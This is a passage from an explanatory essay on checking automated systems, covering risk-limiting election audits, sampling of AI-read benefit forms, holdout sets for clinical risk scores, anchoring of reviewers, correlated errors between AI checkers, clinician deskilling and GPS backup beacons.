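| Ballot comparison, one error of one vote for the winner | 62 | 620 |
| Ballot comparison, one error of two votes for the winner | 118 | 1,180 |

The drawback is that officials need the machine's reading of every ballot and a way to find the matching piece of paper. In 2012, no federally certified American system reported readings of individual ballots. Merced County in California worked around this in 2011 by rescanning all 7,120 ballots from a city election. A doctoral student interpreted the images with his own software, and the county posted his readings online before the random draw so that nobody could change them afterwards. The four people present each chose two digits of the seed for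 the draw. They compared 198 ballots with the student's readings and found no differences. This also confirmed the official winners, because the student's readings and the official count had produced the same ones.

A benefits office is better placed to do this check than most election officials because it already has the AI's reading of every form and a reference number linking each reading to its paper form. It can therefore compare the two directly. It should lock the readings before anyone knows which forms will be sampled, as Merced County did.

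### Recent audits in the United States

Seven states required risk-limiting audits as of August 2026, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*. Thirty-six required traditional audits, in which officials typically check a set share of precincts or machines. Some of these states let officials run a risk-limiting audit instead.

Georgia's legislature expanded the state's election audits in 2026. The May primary audit covered two contests. In November, the state began a record 20 audits, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws* gives the maximum risk limit as 6% in 2026 and 5% from 2028.

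County staff counted 1,050,204 ballots in 600 batches, and 99.98% of the votes they checked matched the reported results, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). Officials said the remaining 0.02%, about 300 votes, was within the normal error of a hand count. That is plausible, but someone would have to recheck those ballots to know whether the hand count or the machine count was wrong.

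Georgia had to count so many ballots because it samples whole batches, and staff have to count every ballot in a batch they draw. Stark (2023) calculates that the state's 2022 audit, which covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, could have used about 1,300 with a newer method that compares individual cards. An office that keeps its paper in boxes can also sample either whole boxes or individual forms. Pulling 3,000 forms from 3,000 places is tedious, but the office would learn much less about the whole archive from checking three full boxes of 1,000, because the forms in one box were probably scanned on the same machine in the same week.

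Texas began its first required audit in November 2026, after a Senate race that the Democrat James Talarico won by 12 percentage points. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) quotes the former CBS correspondent Lara Logan, who called the audit "worse than useless" because it covers only a fraction of the votes. The activist Joe Oltmann wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit" and demanded a full hand count.

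Logan and Oltmann are wrong about the fraction of ballots that must be checked. At a 12-point margin, a ballot-polling audit with a 10% risk limit needs only about 320 ballots on average, however many people voted. Logan also wanted officials to check voters' citizenship and addresses, which neither an audit of the count nor a full hand count can do. Oltmann's other demand, that officials publish their custody records, is more reasonable.

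### When the audit is expensive or the paper is unreliable

Sampling may save no work when a contest is very close. In the 2020 presidential election, Georgia's machine count put Joe Biden 0.3% ahead of Donald Trump, and staff in all 159 counties counted about five million ballots by hand, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020). By the formulas above, ballot polling at a 10% risk limit would have needed about half a million ballots on average. A comparison audit that found no errors would have needed 1,600.

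The hand count confirmed the winner, but its totals did not replace the reported ones. Verified Voting considers it unclear whether Georgia's audits are binding. This matters because the guarantee assumes that a full count can overturn a wrong result.

Poor custody is a more basic problem, because if someone has swapped ballots, even a careful sample can confirm the wrong winner. Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence that the paper is intact, the audit "might be mere theater". *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) therefore treats checking custody and the risk-limiting audit as two parts of one procedure.

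The ballot manifest has to be trustworthy too. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) explains that the manifest should not depend on the voting software, and that best practice is to handle every ballot in the election when creating it. An office should likewise check the AI system's list of forms against the mailroom's count of envelopes before drawing a sample from that list.

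Stark raises a further objection in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*. Some voting machines print ballots for voters, who rarely check them, so an audit can confirm that the ballots were counted accurately even if they misstate what voters chose. Georgia uses such machines at polling places statewide, so its audits are good evidence that the scanners counted the paper correctly but much weaker evidence that the paper matched voters' choices.

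### Rare groups need their own samples

A simple random sample contains few cases from small groups, where errors are often concentrated. For Enhanced Voting's *Ballot Image Audit Report* (2026), auditors checked images of almost 2.1 million ballots from Georgia's May primary. Hand-marked ballots made up only 2% of the total but accounted for 143 of the 159 images with discrepancies.

With 3,000 images drawn at random from the whole set, auditors would have had only about a 20% chance of finding any of the 159. The sample would have contained about 63 hand-marked ballots. If they had instead drawn 1,500 from the hand-marked ballots and 1,500 from the rest, the chance would have been over 99%. (These were checks of scanned images, so they could not reveal anything the scanner had altered.)

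Dividing cases into groups and sampling each one separately is called *stratified sampling*. To get an overall error rate, the office has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of all cases. Suppose auditors find five errors in the 1,500 hand-marked ballots they sampled and none in the other 1,500. The hand-marked error rate is 0.33%, but hand-marked ballots are only 2.1% of all ballots, so the overall rate is about 0.007%. Dividing the five errors by the 3,000 sampled ballots would give 0.17%, more than 20 times too high.

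A benefits office might take separate samples of handwritten forms, forms in less common languages and forms from each scanner. If 50 scanners share a sample of 3,000 forms, each has only about 60. Finding no errors in those 60 rules out only error rates above about 5% for that scanner. The office could keep more forms per scanner, or accept that it will detect large faults in a single scanner quickly but smaller ones only after several years of samples.

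### Choosing the sample so that nobody can predict it

Keeping every 300th form is a poor method because anyone who knows which forms will be checked can take extra care with them. A regular interval may also line up with a pattern in the process, such as the first page of each batch.

Forms arrive every day, so the office can't wait until it has a million and then draw 3,000. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) solves a similar problem for elections by including each ballot in the sample independently with a fixed probability. Poll workers can start on election night, before they know the margin, and they don't need a manifest of the ballots. At a 1% sampling rate and a 5% risk limit, the method would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the 2016 presidential result in each of 42 states, if the reported margins were right.

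An office could give each form a 0.3% chance of selection. At the end of each day, once the AI's readings are saved and locked, someone outside the team that runs the system draws a random seed, and a program uses it to pick the forms. With a million forms a year, this selects about 3,000, give or take roughly a hundred. The same outsider should store them. If a selected form later goes missing, the office should count it as an error, because otherwise losing a form that the AI misread would improve the results.

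### Keeping everything, a sample, or everything for a while

A sample will rarely settle an individual dispute, however well the office chooses it. If the office keeps 0.3% of forms, there is a 99.7% chance that the form on which the claimant wrote £185 is gone. She has a good chance of having her original checked only if the office keeps every form, at least for some time.

The table compares four policies for an office that receives a million forms a year. The storage costs are based on about 4 pence per form per year, the rough figure for the probate archive in England and Wales, and exclude staff time for sampling and checking.

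| What the office keeps | Forms in storage | Storage per year | Dispute after three months | Dispute after three years | Fault discovered after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for ten years | 10 million | £400,000 | Form available | Form available | Can measure and correct it |
| A random 3,000 a year for ten years | 30,000 | £1,200 | Form almost always gone | Form almost always gone | Can measure it but correct few cases |
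| Everything for six months | 500,000 | £20,000 | Form available | Form gone | Can check only the last six months |
| Everything for six months, and a random 3,000 a year for ten years | About 530,000 | About £21,000 | Form available | Form almost always gone | Can measure it but correct few cases |

The combined policy costs little more than keeping everything for six months and looks like the best value for most routine paperwork. The office can base the shorter period on how long people usually take to complain after a decision, but it should keep any form already in dispute until the case is over. The argument for keeping everything is much stronger where a single error can ruin someone, as with a criminal conviction.

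The six months also give the office time to expand its audit. Election officials can expand a sample to a full count because they still have all the ballots. An office can do the same only until it destroys the other 99.7% of its forms, so it should check each sample promptly and decide in advance what error rate will make it stop destroying paper and read more forms. If the first 1,500 forms from a half-year reveal a serious fault, staff can still go back to the other 498,500.

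The sample becomes more useful for checking older forms as it grows. After eight years it would hold 24,000 originals, including about 480 from a scanner that handled 2% of the forms. If someone then discovered a fault in that model of scanner, staff could compare the 480 originals with their scans. Finding no errors would rule out an error rate above about 0.6%. If staff did find errors, they would have a reason to write to everyone whose form had gone through that scanner.

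## Keeping cases and judgements free of AI influence

A stored paper form is good evidence partly because the AI that reads it can't change what the claimant wrote. Other evidence is easier to contaminate. Doctors may prevent an illness that a model predicted, a reviewer may see the model's answer before giving her own, and a second AI model may make the same mistakes as the first. An organisation can then wrongly believe it has an independent check.

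### When a prediction prevents what it predicts

Suppose a hospital's risk score flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would have a stroke within a year if nobody treated them. Doctors treat them all, and only 60 have a stroke. If the hospital retrains its model on these records, the new model will put such patients' risk at 6% instead of 30%. Doctors who trust the new score may stop treating such patients, and more of them will then have strokes. An auditor who compared the old predictions with what happened would also wrongly conclude that the old model had overestimated the risk.

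Researchers call this *performative prediction*. The hospital can't avoid it by studying flagged patients whom doctors left untreated, because the doctors usually had a reason not to treat them, such as that a patient looked healthier than her score implied. Records of treatment don't fully solve the problem either, because doctors weigh the score along with everything else they know, and it is hard to say what they would have done without it.

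Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose keeping a group of patients out of the score's reach:

1. Developers train the first score on patients treated before any score existed.
2. Shortly before each update, the hospital picks a group of patients at random and calculates no score for them. Doctors treat them as they would have done without the model.
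3. Everyone else gets a score as usual.
4. Once the outcomes are known, developers train the new score on the held-out patients only.
5. The new score replaces the old one, and the hospital draws a fresh holdout set before the next update.

Held-out patients still see a doctor and can have any treatment. The new score therefore estimates a patient's risk under ordinary care, which is what a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to do more.

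The method works best for outcomes that appear quickly. QRISK3, a British score, predicts heart disease and stroke over ten years, so developers would have to wait most of a decade to see how the held-out patients fared.

### How many people to hold out

A larger holdout set leaves more patients without a score, but it makes the next score more accurate for everybody else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total harm as:

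total harm = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here N is the number of patients and n is the number held out. The average harm to a patient without a score is k₁, and k₂(n) is the average harm to a patient whose score was trained on data from those n people. Each additional person held out improves the score less than the one before, so beyond some value of n the improvement no longer makes up for the harm to those held out.

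If k₂(n) has the form c + a/n, the total is lowest when n = √(aN / (k₁ − c)). A service with four times as many patients then needs a holdout set only twice as large, so the share of patients held out shrinks as the service grows.

The paper's main theorem also lets the hospital choose how often to update. It measures harm as the excess over what a perfect score would cause, and shows that this excess can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is now the number of patients a year. To get this rate, the hospital updates about N^(1/3) times a year and holds out about N^(1/3) patients each time. There are three sources of harm:

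- The hospital holds out N^(1/3) × N^(1/3) = N^(2/3) patients a year.
- A score's error falls in proportion to 1/n, so N patients with slightly inaccurate scores suffer harm proportional to N / N^(1/3) = N^(2/3).
- A score goes out of date between updates. The gap is 1/N^(1/3) of a year, and across N patients this again gives N^(2/3).

With 1,000 times as many patients, the excess harm would be only about 100 times as large. If the hospital kept its old score, or retrained on patients whom the score had already influenced, the harm would grow at least in proportion to the number of patients, so by a factor of 1,000 or more.

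The theorem describes growth and is not a practical schedule. A service with a million patients a year that followed it literally would update its score 100 times a year and hold out 100 people each time. The theorem also assumes that risks change gradually and that harm rises with the square of the score's error. If the hospital updates only every five years, whatever its size, the harm from outdated scores grows in proportion to N and the N^(2/3) result no longer holds.

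### The pre-eclampsia example

Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has small risks of its own, so doctors don't give it to everyone. A score called ASPRE helps them decide who should get it, based on measurements from early pregnancy.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a population of five million with 80,000 pregnancies a year, in which developers update ASPRE every five years, so N is about 400,000. They assume that doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women who seem most at risk. Without the score, doctors following existing guidelines would include only about 20% of the women who develop pre-eclampsia in that group.

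The best holdout set has 10,271 women, or 2.6% of the total, with a 90% range of 8,103 to 12,438. The expected total is 8,172 cases of pre-eclampsia over the five years. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about how accuracy improves with data, gives 13,313 women and 8,164 cases. The two sizes differ by about 3,000 women but the totals by only eight cases, so the exact size hardly matters near the best value. The researchers advise making the set slightly too big, because harm can rise much faster when it is too small.

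If no woman had a score, there would be 8,800 cases at a risk of 2.2%, or 9,400 at 2.35%; the paper gives both figures for the risk without a score. The plan would therefore prevent roughly 630 to 1,230 cases. The held-out women would have about 17 to 32 extra cases between them.

These numbers illustrate the method and are not a forecast. The researchers had no access to the original ASPRE data and used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves. They also describe aspirin as lowering the risk to 63% of its untreated level but use 37% in the formula, which makes the drug look much more effective. The example only compares holdout sets of different sizes, so it doesn't show how many cases there would be if doctors kept using the old score.

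### Is it fair to the people held out?

A woman in the holdout set goes without a score that her doctors believe would help her. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that this looks "ethically tenuous" but argue that having no holdout set is often worse, because the score then becomes inaccurate for everyone, while a holdout set limits the harm to a small group. They make an exception where it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score.

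This reply is more convincing about the total harm than about the harm to the individual. The woman is pregnant now, but the better score will help women who become pregnant after her. Random selection at least gives everyone the same chance of being held out, and if she has been pregnant before, she may have benefited from an earlier group's sacrifice.

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues examine the objection more closely in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), though two of them also worked on the original proposal. They point out that the usual defence of medical trials, that doctors don't know which treatment is better, doesn't apply here because a hospital that holds people out already believes its score works.

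Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them could be wrong for everyone else. A hospital system could instead withhold scores from whole hospitals chosen at random. Patients in the same hospital would then get the same care, but a patient's chance of getting a score would depend on where she lived.

Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout set defensible for SPARRA, which predicts a Scottish patient's risk of an emergency admission over the next year. Family doctors use the score alongside much other information, and any harm from not having it would probably be small and slow. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Withholding a warning could be fatal, and the patients are too ill to give proper consent.

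An inaccurate score does the most damage where patients depend on it most. A hospital that can't justify a holdout set for sepsis still has the feedback problem, so it should at least keep its records from before it introduced the model. It may never be able to collect such data again.

### Random groups in real systems

Chislett and colleagues describe holdout sets in medicine as "not yet standard", but they mention a randomised trial in Wales in which family practices began using a score for emergency admissions at different times. Practices still waiting for the score provided the comparison, so this kind of comparison ends once every practice has it.

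The software for a permanent holdout set exists. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, describe a system at Stanford that can randomly decide whether doctors see a model's prediction. They used it to run 12 models without showing doctors the predictions, but don't report a holdout set in routine care.

Payment companies have the same problem, since they never learn whether a payment they blocked was fraudulent. They can find out by letting through a few suspicious payments, chosen at random. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a 2015 talk about Stripe, Manapat recommended adding randomness to a live system to evaluate the current model and train the next one.

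The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses randomly selected requests for benefit advances to check a fraud model. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. The model refers risky requests to staff, who decide whether to pay. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff also receive randomly selected requests, and the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud.

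Here the people in the random group undergo a check that most of them would otherwise have avoided, but they don't lose the benefit of a prediction. Imposing this check is easier to justify than withholding medical advice. When staff approve a request that the model flagged, the typical delay is one day.

The published ratio doesn't show the underlying fraud rates. "Three times" could mean that staff find fraud in 6% of flagged requests and 2% of random ones, or in 60% and 20%. In the first case, 94 of every 100 people the model flags would be honest. DWP also withholds details of its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses the random group for retraining, which would reduce the feedback problem.

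### Reviewers who have seen the AI's answer

People can also contaminate the evidence if the AI influences how they judge a case. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* They had 410 paid online workers read excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston and choose the themes that applied, such as distrust of vaccines. Five people judged each excerpt, and a theme counted as correct if at least three chose it. Only some workers saw suggestions from an AI model.

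For the New York excerpts, workers who saw no suggestions agreed with 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. Workers who saw its suggestions agreed with 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. They were no faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident.

The researchers then graded GPT-4 against each group's labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrong labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted workers' labels and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. The model's answers were identical both times, so the whole improvement came from the reference labels.

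The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about New Yorkers. Without the suggestions, workers found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, compared with 19 when they had the suggestions.

Reasonable people can disagree about the theme of a conversation, so some workers may have moved from one defensible answer to another. Clerks reading a handwritten number are probably harder to sway, but a clerk who sees "£135" already filled in next to a badly written 185 may well read it as 135. The office will then count her reading as confirmation that the AI was right.

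### Respondents who use AI without saying so

People may also use AI to write part of the answers an organisation collects from them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, two websites where people answer questions for money. They recorded typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs to detect AI use in written answers. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

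Each group had only about 50 people, and nobody knows for certain who used AI. Xu and Malkin also counted people as AI users if they wrote their own answer and asked a model to tidy the language. Earlier studies they review give estimates between 21% and 46%, but used very different tasks and methods. Still, the difference between the two websites is so large that an organisation shouldn't assume the people it pays for answers write them themselves.

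Politely asking people not to use AI may help. When the researchers did this on Prolific, they detected no AI use. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, which reduced AI use but made the answers worse. This suggests that some respondents were not going to answer carefully with or without AI.

### Blinding and its limits

Reviewers can avoid being swayed if they don't see the AI's answer until they have given their own. This is a form of *blinding*, the practice of hiding information that could bias a judgement. A benefits office could do it like this:

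1. A clerk reads the rent from the paper form on a screen that doesn't show the AI's reading.
2. The system saves her answer so that she can't change it.
3. If the two readings differ, a second person looks at the form and decides between them without knowing which came from the AI.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labels for short texts in several languages, also showed annotators the model's output only after they had made their own judgement. An expert later reviewed the disagreements. The model had caught some examples that people had missed, such as an Italian sentence complaining that a dish didn't look vegetarian. Because the annotators had answered first, the researchers could see what people missed without the model's help.

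As in a dual run, a benefits office should also recheck a random share of the forms on which the clerk and the AI agree, in case both made the same mistake.

DWP mixes the cases its model refers for fraud review with randomly selected cases. Reviewers see no risk score and don't know whether the model referred a case. This stops a high score from influencing them, but they may still guess that most of the cases they see are suspicious.

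DWP also treats reviewers' decisions as correct when it evaluates the model. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although reviewers were equally likely to refuse the two groups after a referral. DWP took this mismatch as a reason to retrain the model. But if reviewers had been unfairly strict with non-UK nationals, their refusals would have made the model's referrals look justified. Blinding reviewers to the model's output doesn't remove prejudices they already have.

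Hiding the AI's output also can't undo what people have already learned from working with it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that doctors may learn how a risk score behaves and apply that knowledge to patients who have no score. A clerk who has spent a year correcting an AI form reader may now read forms the way it does, or may have lost some skill at reading them unaided. Giving the held-out cases to separate staff reduces this problem. If an AI scribe wrote the medical note that a reviewer is judging, hiding the final prediction won't restore anything the scribe left out.

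AI reviewers need blinding as well. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which five language models compared two summaries written by the same AI model, with one labelled as the work of an older kind of software. With an ordinary prompt, revealing the labels without changing anything else shifted between 29% and 51% of judgements towards the summary that the labels favoured.

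### When one AI checks another

Suppose an office has 10,000 records with a mistake in them, and two AI models each miss 5% of these mistakes. If what one model misses has nothing to do with what the other misses, only 25 mistakes get past both. But if both models struggle with the same smudged or unusual forms, many more will. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

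share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both models miss exactly the same mistakes. With two miss rates of 5% and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%, so about 260 mistakes would get past both models. The second model catches just under half of what the first one missed, instead of the 95% it would catch if the misses were unrelated.

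Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

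Asking more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

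effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. The panel did no better than its best member, or only negligibly better.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, found similar dependence among the judges but a better result. Its 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt, were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt.

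Gorbett and colleagues are less optimistic about mixing model families. They tested 15 models on true and false statements and read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one reading method, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. The models' individual accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

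They also propose a way to find some shared errors without ground truth. An office can ask each model whether a statement and its opposite are true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But the test catches only models that contradict themselves. A model that has misread £185 as £135 will accept "the rent is below £150" and reject "the rent is £150 or more", so it will pass.

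### When people are the weaker check

Some AI models are now more accurate than the people who check them, so always giving a human the final decision could make results worse. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades others, it scores models better than itself too low, because it marks their correct answers wrong on questions it gets wrong itself. The same must happen when people grade an AI that is better than they are.

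Suppose clerks misread 4% of forms and the AI misreads 1%, mostly different ones. The two readings will differ on about 5% of forms. An office that treats the clerks as correct will report an AI error rate of 5%, five times the true rate. If a new model cuts the AI's errors to 0.1%, the reported rate will fall only to about 4.1%. The office could reject an accurate model because of its own staff's mistakes.

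Human reference labels are also doubtful when annotators overlook some labels in large batches, as happened in *WhoSaidIt*, or when the question has no clear answer. Kohli counts a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the majority of 100 people. When a sentence is ambiguous, a label that nine models agree on may be better than the majority's, so some of the 9.1% may not be real errors.

A person's own answer is the right standard when the question is what they think or have experienced. No AI model is a better source than a survey respondent on whether she minds drones over her garden. But a clerk has no such authority on how much rent a claimant pays. If the clerk and the AI disagree, the landlord's records are better evidence than either answer.

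A less accurate person can be a more useful second checker than another AI model if her mistakes differ from the first model's. The table uses Gorbett and colleagues' formula to show how many errors in a set of records get past both checkers when the first, an AI model, misses 5% of them. The miss rates and correlations are invented.

| Second checker | Misses on its own | Correlation with the first model | Missed by both |
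|---|---|---|---|
| Similar AI model | 5% | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| Better AI model | 2% | 0.5 | 1.6% |
| Person | 10% | 0 | 0.5% |
| Person | 10% | 0.2 | 1.8% |

The person misses five times as many errors as the better AI model, but if her misses are unrelated to the first model's, she leaves less than a third as many undetected. This advantage disappears if the correlation between her misses and the first model's rises above about 0.17. That could easily happen, because bad handwriting is hard for everyone to read. The advantage could also disappear if the second AI model became accurate enough. An office can measure the correlation by giving both checkers the same deliberately altered records, as long as the alterations resemble the mistakes the system really makes.

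## Keeping manual methods usable, and what fallbacks cost

A clerk can catch errors that a second AI model would miss, but only if she can still read forms well without help. An organisation may keep a manual method to check its automated system, to replace that system during a failure, or both. Checking requires a few skilled people who can work slowly through a sample, while replacing the system requires enough staff, equipment and supplies, ready at any time, to handle every urgent case.

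### Counting blood cells by hand

Hospital laboratories show how large the difference is. A doctor who suspects an infection, an allergy or leukaemia often asks what share of a patient's white blood cells belongs to each type. An automated analyser classifies thousands of cells in about a minute, mostly by size and how they scatter light. In the older method, a technologist spreads a drop of blood on a slide, stains it and identifies the cells one by one under a microscope.

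The manual count is still the reference method for judging analysers. Under H20, a standard from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, two trained examiners each identify 200 cells on separate slides of the same blood sample, and the laboratory combines their counts into one 400-cell result. It repeats this for about 200 samples, some healthy and some abnormal, and compares the results with the analyser's.

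Even a perfect examiner gets a slightly different answer each time, because she sees only a few hundred of the patient's cells. If a type makes up a share p of all the white cells and she counts n of them:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The table shows the 95% margin of error for a type that makes up 5% of the cells, and the chance of missing a rarer type.

| Cells counted | Margin of error for a 5% type | Chance of seeing none of a 1% type |
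|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.3 percentage points | 37% |
| 200 | ±3.0 | 13% |
| 400 | ±2.1 | 2% |
| 10,000, by analyser | ±0.4 | Practically zero |

The analyser is therefore more precise on any single sample than the manual method used to check it. But if it misclassifies one cell type as another, counting 10,000 cells makes the error more consistent without correcting it. A trained person can recognise an abnormal cell by details that the analyser doesn't measure.

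The examiners' random errors also largely cancel out over many samples. Across 200 samples, the margin of error from counting shrinks to about ±0.15 points, so the laboratory would notice an analyser that always read half a point too high.

If an examiner needs ten minutes to classify 200 cells, the whole comparison takes about 67 hours, or less than a week for two people. If the analysers fail in a laboratory that handles 1,000 samples a day, the manual work is much greater. Even if staff count only 100 cells per sample, taking five minutes for each sample, they need 83 hours at the microscope every day. That would occupy eleven people for full eight-hour shifts, and they would still lack the analyser's other measurements, such as haemoglobin. In practice, the laboratory would have to count only the urgent samples.

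Some laboratories use software that photographs the cells on a slide and suggests a type for each one. A technologist who has seen those suggestions can no longer check the software independently, so the laboratory needs some examiners who still classify cells unaided.

### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

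*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

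The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall, but the new patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

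One result in the paper makes a change of patients more plausible. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. If the tool helps, as many trials suggest, the rate should have risen unless the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had become worse at finding them even with help. The difference could also be chance.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI.

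| | Polish study | Norwegian trial, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| When they worked without AI | On AI-free days, while still using it on others | After the hospitals had removed it |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Finds before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Finds without AI afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Change in the odds of a find, with 95% range | −31% (−47% to −11%) | −7% (−24% to +12%) |

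The two ranges overlap. A 24% fall in the odds would lower the Norwegian doctors' detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. It could also have missed a decline in finding very small growths. The less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before AI and 36.3% after it, but three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, and the difference disappeared after adjustment.

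Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and fade once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital that gives up its AI tool permanently more than one whose tool fails without warning. Neither study measured how doctors perform on the first day of such a failure.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years, although the doctors may have improved with experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the research inconsistent. An organisation should treat skill loss as a plausible risk and measure it in its own staff.

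Omer Ahmad of University College London recommends regular practice and performance monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*. The Polish doctors were already working without AI in about half of their later examinations (648 of 1,382). If AI caused their detection to fall, that much practice wasn't enough to prevent it. Less attention on AI-free days would explain the fall better than rusty technique, and monitoring might help more with inattention than extra practice would.

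The AI also looks less useful when compared with the figures from before the launch. It seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% in the second period, but that was still 3.1 points below the doctors' own earlier rate.

### Radio beacons as a backup to GPS

The United States keeps a network of radio beacons, called VORs, as a backup to GPS, the satellite system that most aircraft now navigate by. GPS signals are weak, and people can jam them or send false ones. A VOR sends a signal that a receiver on board uses to work out the aircraft's direction from the beacon, so pilots can fly from one beacon to the next without satellites.

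The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to keep only part of the beacon network because it considered the whole too expensive. According to FAA (2011), the 967 beacons cost more than $110 million a year to operate, more than 80% were past their economic life, and replacing them all would cost over $1 billion.

The FAA's *Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2016) explains how the agency chose which beacons to keep. The central rule is that a pilot who loses GPS anywhere in the contiguous United States should have an airport within 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) where she can land using ground-based signals, without GPS or radar. Planners first picked the airports, preferring those that needed the fewest beacons. They then added other beacons to the list to provide a signal everywhere from 5,000 feet above the ground, and kept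 most of the beacons in the western mountains.

The FAA could remove so many because it found that the signals were usable farther away than its standards had assumed. At 5,000 feet, the planned range of a typical beacon rose from 40 to 70 nautical miles, which roughly triples the area it covers. The FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025) describes a plan to go from 896 beacons to 594, with 194 designated airports. The 896 are FAA-owned beacons in the contiguous states, which is why the total is lower than in 2011. Airliners also have a backup that uses distance signals from other ground stations.

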